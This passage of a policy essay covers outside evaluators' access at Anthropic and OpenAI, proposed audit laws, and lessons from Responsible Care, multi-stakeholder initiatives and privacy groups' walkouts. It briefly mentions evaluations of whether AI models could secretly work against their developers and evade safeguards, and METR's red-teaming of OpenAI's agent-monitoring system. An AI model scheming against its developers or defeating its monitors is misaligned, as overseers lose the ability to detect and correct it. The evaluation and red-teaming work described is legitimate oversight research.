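Despite the promise of editorial freedom, until at least 5 October both companies sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals, and one proposal was for employees to watch the evaluators as they worked. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and its position seems to have softened by 8 October.

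A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Under the terms reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

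Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started at this level by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may give it more freedom later. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also means an evaluator has to please Anthropic before it can criticise the company freely.

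Redactions can make access much less useful, as an earlier project showed. From August to October, under an arrangement separate from the new one, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

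Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded the point. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would have helped competitors go faster too, increasing the risk METR was worried about. That is a fair argument about training methods, but it would also justify hiding almost anything that bears on the pace of AI development. A third party that could read the full report and judge each redaction would therefore be useful.

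METR has published conclusions unfavourable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that part of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, shortly before the planned flotation, METR wrote that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic gave METR more access after the first criticism, which is some evidence that it does not punish unfavourable findings.

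### OpenAI's narrower terms

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The terms below come from OpenAI's and the assessors' announcements, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with restrictions on quoting employees |
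| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings |

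thezvi calls these credible partners doing valuable work, and also concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman had pledged. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, she says, and none can read the internal messages in which staff discuss their work. The same criticism appears in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), although the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

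OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, but Apollo has to tell OpenAI before it does so. That will make those employees less willing to report something awkward.

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo can't find the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it may not tell readers what the engineer said.

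Readers can infer less from a refusal the more often OpenAI refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose employees make 100 statements, 20 of which would embarrass the company, and OpenAI declines to confirm any of those 20. If it also declines to confirm 4 of the 80 harmless ones because they contain trade secrets, 83% of its refusals concern embarrassing statements, and readers have good reason to treat a refusal as a warning. If it declines to confirm 40 of the harmless ones, the share falls to a third. A company that treats a great deal as confidential therefore makes its refusals less informative, whether or not it means to.

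### Who pays, and who can end the access

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for its assessments. In August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so no single developer could cut off its funding. The companies do give it access and tokens (free use of their models), which METR also uses for its own research and engineering. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR could probably use its donations to pay for public models, but it can't buy access to unreleased ones, so every organisation in this field depends on the developers to some degree.

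Commercial evaluators have a stronger reason to avoid offending AI companies. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture, which presumably hopes for more contracts from AI companies. thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is a good sign for its independence.

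Either developer could end its evaluators' access. OpenAI could do so by not renewing the agreements it has announced, which last for weeks or months. An evaluator who wants to return has to consider this while writing its report. Publicity is the main protection, since a company that shut out METR after a critical report would draw attention to the criticism.

A lack of time can limit evaluators as much as secrecy does. When METR and another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face incident, their researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Mother Jones reports that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A narrower investigation with enough time can yield more than broad access for a few days. METR reports that two researchers spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses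 to detect misbehaviour by its agents and found several new weaknesses.

### Audits required by law

A legal requirement would stop a developer from ending an audit because it disliked the results. Two California bills introduced in 2025 each address part of this problem. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a better defence if they were sued over harm. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct, and would let people report auditors' misconduct, but it would not oblige developers to hire an auditor. The White House accord calls for outside auditors, but no law sets standards for them.

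According to Curi, OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Curi's sources credit OpenAI's researchers with pushing the company in that direction. Only a legislature or a court could withdraw an auditor's rights under an audit law, although Congress might override the states. The law would still need to specify who chooses the auditor and who can read an unredacted report. If the developer decides both, a statutory auditor could have less freedom than METR has at Anthropic.

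## What older multi-stakeholder bodies show

Most of the bodies that advise frontier AI developers are less than ten years old, and there are too few of them to compare statistically. Bodies in older industries have longer records. Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, covered enough plants for economists to compare its members with non-members. Like the Frontier Model Forum, it is run by an industry. Evidence about bodies that include critics comes mainly from human rights initiatives.

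### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US public blamed the chemical industry as a whole, and favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

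The codes listed what companies had to manage but set no performance targets. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled no one for at least the first decade.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members improved anyway. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

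US law requires such plants to report their toxic emissions each year. King and Lenox added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to chemicals for which a smaller spill must be reported as an emergency. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below what they estimated was normal that year for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. A company that cut its emissions only as fast as everyone else therefore showed no improvement.

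Companies that joined the programme were dirtier than others of similar size in the same branch of industry. Afterwards, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members', by 0.045 points a year. This gap is small compared with the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes, which was about 0.4. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, a test that relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not sped up improvement than that it had slowed it down.

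The results for total emissions are similar. From 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members, compared with about 2 for members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the study, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts even if it had done no better than non-members.

King and Lenox acknowledged other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start, or they may have improved in ways the data did not cover.

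### Why companies may join and do little

The result fits the economic argument about free riders, who enjoy a shared benefit without paying for it. Suppose 50 equal companies share a reputation, and each can spend $10 million on safety to raise the reputation's total value by $50 million, or $1 million per company. If they all spend the money, each gains $50 million, or $40 million after its own spending. A company that spends nothing while the other 49 pay gains $49 million, which is $9 million more than it would have netted by paying too.

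A voluntary programme can make this worse if outsiders can't tell which members are doing the work. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". A careless company can join to look like a careful one, or reduce its efforts once it has joined and public pressure has eased. The finding that dirtier companies joined more often is consistent with this, although those companies also had the most to learn from other members.

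The programme may have protected companies' reputations even if it did not reduce their emissions. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies more after a major industry crisis than before it, and that this harm declined after the programme began. This protection gave companies a reason to remain members whether or not the codes changed anything at their plants.

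### Accidents and outside certification

Responsible Care looks better when researchers count accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% from the same baseline. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

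The difference may arise because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. If so, companies would use advice that saves them money and neglect advice that mostly benefits other people.

The association later added outside certification. Quality Digest reports that few people outside the industry knew of or supported the programme, which led to calls for independent oversight. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. If that is right, two academics using public data helped improve an industry programme, which is more than many advisers inside companies ever achieve.

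Certification became mandatory in 2005, and members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007. To test its effect, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013, draft) compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at plants that never needed certification, so that anything affecting the whole industry would cancel out. The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 plants and finds no significant effect on accidents.

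Such tests could miss a small effect, but there are also reasons to expect little change. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not that its emissions were low. Legal requirements had also expanded, so that by 2002 only a quarter of what Responsible Care required went beyond them, compared with 87% in 1988.

### MSI Integrity's review of 40 initiatives

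Multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies and campaigners set standards together, became common in the 1990s in response to scandals over sweatshops, deforestation and corruption. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviews 40 of them, including the Forest Stewardship Council and Fairtrade International. MSI Integrity, which had studied such bodies for a decade, analysed more than 1,500 pages of their rules, interviewed hundreds of people and observed meetings. It judged the initiatives by whether they protected people from abuse, held companies accountable and gave victims a remedy.

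MSI Integrity concluded that the "grand experiment" of multi-stakeholder initiatives "has failed". Only 13% of the initiatives had representatives of the affected people, such as farm workers, on their governing bodies, and never as a majority. Campaign groups were supposed to counterbalance the companies, but they had less money and usually needed corporate votes to change a rule. Delay also favoured the companies, because it used up the campaigners' time.

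Enforcement was weak as well. Most of the initiatives did not require unannounced inspections. Of the 18 that could discipline members, 11 published the names of those they had suspended or expelled. Of the 27 with a complaints procedure, 7 disclosed the outcomes of individual complaints. MSI Integrity still thought the initiatives useful for learning, experimenting and building trust, as long as governments did not treat them as a substitute for regulation.

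Bennett Freeman, who co-founded one of the 40 and sat on the boards of others, replied on the blog of the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic. He argued that the bodies are too varied to generalise about easily, and that their founders meant them to supplement governments, not replace them. He added that it is hard to show that an abuse did not happen. *Response to MSI Integrity report*, by ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards, cites evidence of benefits for small farmers' profits and tree cover, but accepts that standards alone can do only a limited amount for human rights.

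Both critics were defending bodies they had worked with, but their objections have some merit. Unlike King and Lenox, MSI Integrity did not compare members with similar companies outside the initiatives. Its findings about procedures are solid, because anyone can check whether a body publishes the outcomes of complaints. Its verdict of failure is less certain, because it relies partly on a lack of evidence that the initiatives worked. However, it is fair to expect bodies that claim to protect people to check whether they do, and only 5 of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effects on the people affected in the previous five years.

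### EFF leaves the Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which Freeman co-founded, was the only technology body in the review. Companies, human rights groups, investors and academics set it up in 2008 to agree on how internet companies should respond when governments demand censorship or users' data. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook were members by 2013, and independent assessors examined whether companies followed its principles.

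The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, helped negotiate the GNI's creation. It resigned on 10 October 2013, four months after Edward Snowden began revealing the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency. EFF (2013) said it could no longer put its name to joint statements with the member companies, because US secrecy rules prevented them from telling other members what the government had made them do to their own security systems. It also doubted that independent audits would uncover secret government interference.

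The GNI had not refused EFF's demand, but it had no power to grant it. Three weeks later it backed a letter in which six technology companies asked the Senate for surveillance reform, and said the reforms should also protect people outside the United States (*GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms*, 2013). Later that month it signed an open letter to Congress welcoming the USA FREEDOM Act (*Civil Society Groups and Tech Companies Call for Surveillance Reform*, 2013). The GNI thus publicly supported much the same reforms as EFF, which had just left it.

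Congress passed a version of that act in June 2015. It ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records and let companies publish more about the orders they receive. EFF had pressed for reform, but so had the GNI, other campaigners and the companies, and Snowden's disclosures had already drawn attention to the issue. EFF had also been suing the NSA since 2008, throughout its time as a GNI member. So leaving doesn't seem to have gained it much influence, although it did end EFF's implied endorsement of companies whose conduct it couldn't check.

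### Privacy groups leave the face recognition talks

In February 2014, the US Commerce Department began talks on a voluntary code for companies that use face recognition. EFF walked out of these talks too, in June 2015, this time with eight other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The privacy groups wanted companies to get people's consent before using the technology to identify them.

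After 16 months, the groups tried to get agreement that a company needs consent to identify someone by name as they walk down a public street, if that person has never heard of the company. By the groups' account, no company or trade association in the talks would agree, even in this extreme case. The groups decided that the talks could not produce adequate protection.

The department said it was disappointed and continued with the remaining participants, mostly industry representatives. In June 2016 they agreed on recommendations that encouraged companies to be open about their use of face recognition but did not ask them to get consent before identifying someone. The walkout failed to secure that demand, but it made it harder to present the recommendations as a compromise with privacy advocates.

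The groups did better in Illinois, where a 2008 law requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face and lets people sue if they don't. The ACLU, EFF and others filed a brief in a case before the state's supreme court, which ruled in 2019 that people could sue without proving harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a class action under the law.

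The ACLU then used it against Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet so that its customers could identify strangers. The companies had refused to rule out a very similar use in 2015. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private businesses and individuals across the United States.

That was far more than the talks had offered. But the law was already seven years old when the groups walked out, and they could have sued without leaving the talks. If they had stayed, however, companies might have pointed to a code with the groups' names on it as evidence that consent was unnecessary. Access Now made a similar judgement when it left the Partnership on AI to campaign for bans.

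### What applies to frontier AI

The free-rider problem should be smaller among frontier developers because there are few of them. If four equal companies shared the reputation in the earlier example, each would get back $12.5 million of the $50 million that its own $10 million produced, so it would have a reason to spend the money whatever the others did.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear power companies check one another's safety. According to the research they cite, the institute was highly successful. It had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice passed its findings to that regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also have few members, but they compete fiercely, and no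 US regulator could shut down a model on its advice.

The small number of companies also makes it harder to find out whether a programme works. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 companies, most of them outside the programme, while the Frontier Model Forum has six members and few comparable companies outside it. King and Lenox also had a legally required measure of emissions, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Counting catastrophes would not help much, because a developer that has never had one may have been careful or lucky, and waiting for more data could be disastrous.

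The experience with certification applies more directly. Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard under which Anthropic is certified, examine how a company manages risk, much as Responsible Care's auditors did. The audits promised in the White House accord could have as little effect if auditors only confirm that each company has the right teams and procedures. Auditors learn more about whether safeguards work by trying to defeat them, as METR did with one developer's system for monitoring its AI agents.

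Responsible Care took almost 16 years to go from ratification to mandatory certification, and the face recognition talks took 28 months to produce voluntary advice. AI developers can replace their leading models several times in 28 months. A body this slow might finish its rules for one kind of system when companies are already selling another, so there may not be time to correct a weak governance programme gradually.

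EFF's difficulty at the GNI could also recur. Developers choose much of the secrecy around frontier models, so they can relax it by contract, as Anthropic has done for METR. But if governments classify their test results, a company may be unable to tell its advisers about a danger. Advisers could ask beforehand to be told when a company is legally barred from telling them something, though secrecy rules may forbid even that.

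Critics who leave an AI body may not have a law as useful as the one privacy groups had in Illinois, which let the ACLU sue Clearview. Under California's SB 53, only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from a developer that breaks its own safety framework. In the EU, the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. A campaign group can send evidence to either of them, but it can't sue the developer under those provisions.
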